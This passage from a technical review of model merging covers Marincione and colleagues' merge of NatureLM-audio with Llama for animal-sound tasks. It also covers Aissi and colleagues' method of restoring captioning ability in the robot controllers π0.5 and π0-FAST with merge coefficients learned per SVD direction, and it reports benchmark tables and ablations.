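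NatureLM-audio could tell whether a recording contained one zebra finch or several with 66% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Even just reversing the order of the two options in the prompt cut this to 52%.

Marincione and colleagues merged the model with Llama by multiplying the LoRA correction by α, as Dash and colleagues did. At α = 0.7, accuracy on the two-name prompt rose from 6% to 45% for marine mammals and from 12% to 63% for birds. Below α = 0.5, it dropped sharply. Accuracy on the single-name prompts fell steadily as α decreased, so merging reduced the model's knowledge of animals. The two-name score still rose at first because the unmerged model could already recognize the animals but couldn't follow the request.

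The same explanation fits the improvement in Aya Vision's answers about images. Marincione and colleagues provide more direct evidence for it, because they used separate prompts on the same recordings to measure the model's specialist knowledge and its ability to use that knowledge.

They then tested species from families that were absent from the training data. For each of 425 recordings, the model had to choose from 40 names listed in the prompt. F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.28, a large improvement, but the model was still a poor classifier. In a simpler test with only two species, a songbird and a porpoise, the model rarely confused the two at α from 0.6 to 1.0 but often named an animal that wasn't on the list. These invalid answers disappeared as α fell, and the total error was lowest at about 0.4.

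Marincione and colleagues conclude that the sound encoder already represents species well and that the language model's ability to follow the prompt limits performance. The errors support the conclusion about prompt following, but telling a songbird from a porpoise is too easy a task to support the one about the encoder.

The best ratio was 0.7 for the two-name prompt and 0.4 for the unseen species, so a developer would have to compromise. Marincione and colleagues do not mention using separate recordings to choose α, so the best scores are probably slightly too high. The merge clearly made the model better at following instructions about recordings, but the study included no text-only benchmarks, so it is unknown how much of Llama's general ability came back.

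Adding one or five example recordings per species to the prompt did not consistently improve the merged model's performance at any merging ratio. Neither Llama nor NatureLM-audio had trained on prompts with several recordings, so merging had no such skill to restore.

### Robot controllers and the failure of a single ratio

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot controller that starts as a model that reads images and text, then learns actions as a new output modality by training on recorded robot movements. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the language ability that two of these controllers had lost. Both were built on Google's PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion weights. π0-FAST writes movements as tokens, while π0.5 has a separate action head that refines random noise into a movement over several steps.

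π0.5 lost the ability to write fluent captions even though its training included language tasks. When asked to describe a scene, it produced fragments such as a single object's name, or repeated one word. It scored 9.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference caption's word sequence a model reproduces, while PaliGemma scored 33.6.

#### One coefficient for each direction of change

Averaging the controller with PaliGemma at a single ratio didn't work, so Aissi and colleagues split each change into parts and chose a ratio for each part. For every weight matrix, they proceed as follows:

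1. Subtract PaliGemma's weights from the controller's, which gives the change that robot training made.
2. Apply *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites the change as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. Each of these is one *direction* of change.
3. Give each direction k its own coefficient α(k), between 0 and 1.
4. Add the scaled directions back to PaliGemma:

merged = PaliGemma + α(1) × direction 1 + α(2) × direction 2 + …

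The result is PaliGemma if every coefficient is 0, the controller if every coefficient is 1, and an ordinary merge if the coefficients share any other value. Aissi and colleagues copy the action head unchanged from the controller because PaliGemma has no counterpart to it.

They learn the coefficients by gradient descent, with both sets of original weights frozen. The training data are 5,000 scenes with movements from the controller and 5,000 scenes with captions from PaliGemma. The loss rewards the merged model for reproducing the movements and captions, and for keeping its output probabilities close to those of the two original models. Fitting the roughly 381,600 coefficients takes three hours on one GPU.

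This is no longer strictly merging, because it needs data and a training loop. It is closer to a very small amount of replay, using text generated by the base model instead of the original training data.

#### Caption scores and task success

LIBERO and RoboCasa are simulated tests of robot arms. In LIBERO, the robot has to pick up or place particular objects, while the RoboCasa tasks are set in kitchens and include opening a fridge. The table gives average success over three groups of LIBERO tasks and three RoboCasa tasks. The per-layer row shows AdaMerging, an existing method that learns one coefficient per layer. Aissi and colleagues trained it with the same loss as their own method.

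| Model | Captions (ROUGE-L) | Questions about pictures (%) | LIBERO success (%) | RoboCasa success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 91.3 | 51.3 |
| π0.5, one coefficient per layer | 28.1 | 38.2 | 4.3 | – |
| π0.5, one coefficient per direction | 29.5 | 48.7 | 90.2 | 45.0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| π0-FAST, single ratio of 0.3 | 14.6 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
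| π0-FAST, single ratio of 0.9 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, one coefficient per direction | 18.6 | 28.9 | 71.4 | 65.0 |

For π0.5, the method recovered 83% of the lost caption score. Success on LIBERO fell by about one point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. On RoboCasa it fell by 6.3 points, roughly an eighth of the controller's original success rate. Aissi and colleagues fitted the coefficients only to LIBERO scenes, so the RoboCasa figure is probably the better guide to the loss on unfamiliar tasks. The language recovery is more convincing because the caption scores come from everyday photographs, which look nothing like the simulated scenes.

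Merging worked less well for π0-FAST. The merged model recovered about half of the lost caption score but scored 8.6 points lower on LIBERO and 13.3 lower on RoboCasa. Aissi and colleagues suggest that language and actions are harder to separate in π0-FAST because the same output head produces both, but two controllers are too few to confirm this.

#### Why one ratio failed

With a single merging ratio of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, π0-FAST completed no tasks. One bad movement can ruin a robot task, so success could vanish even if the underlying loss rose only moderately. But the captions were also worse than the parabola predicts. At α = 0.3, the parabola predicts that 91% of the damage disappears, while the merge recovered only 41% of the lost caption score. At α = 0.9, the merged model answered slightly fewer questions about pictures correctly than the unmerged controller.

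The controllers' weights had moved very far from PaliGemma's. Aissi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between PaliGemma's matrices and the controllers', which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. It was 0.80 to 0.85 in the early layers and 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest ones. If the two matrices are equally large, a similarity of 0.7 means the change is about three quarters as large as the original weights. At that distance, Song and Zheng's limit easily allows a ridge of high loss.

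Simple averaging can work for robot controllers. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a successful merge, with one tunable ratio, of a controller with general skills and a version of it fine-tuned on a particular task. The merged controller kept its general skills and handled the new task better under unfamiliar conditions. Averaging a controller with the image-and-text model it came from would combine two models that differ much more.

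#### The largest changes were the ones to drop

Selective merging methods often keep the largest changes. TIES discards the smallest changes, and Neuron-Fusion keeps those in the neurons that changed most. The coefficients learned for π0.5 did the opposite. They averaged 0 for the 200 largest directions in each matrix and rose to about 0.8 near the 1,050th. The merged model still completed about 90% of the LIBERO tasks without the largest changes from robot training.

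Aissi and colleagues also restricted the method to the largest directions and left everything else at PaliGemma's values. With 16 directions per matrix, the merged model wrote good captions but completed no tasks. It completed 64% of tasks with 256 directions and needed 1,024 to pass 90%. They conclude that language recovery depends on a few large directions and robot skill on many small ones. This test doesn't establish the claim about language, because a model that takes only 16 directions from the controller is still almost entirely PaliGemma and should write good captions anyway. The coefficients learned with all directions available are better evidence for that claim.

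Removing parts of the loss showed which ones protected each ability. Without the term for reproducing movements, the robot completed no tasks. Without the distillation term, which keeps the model's word probabilities close to PaliGemma's, the caption score fell from 29.5 to 7.9, below the unmerged controller's score. Leaving out the captions themselves lowered it only to 21.9. The larger drop without distillation fits Cuervo and colleagues' finding that distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary training.
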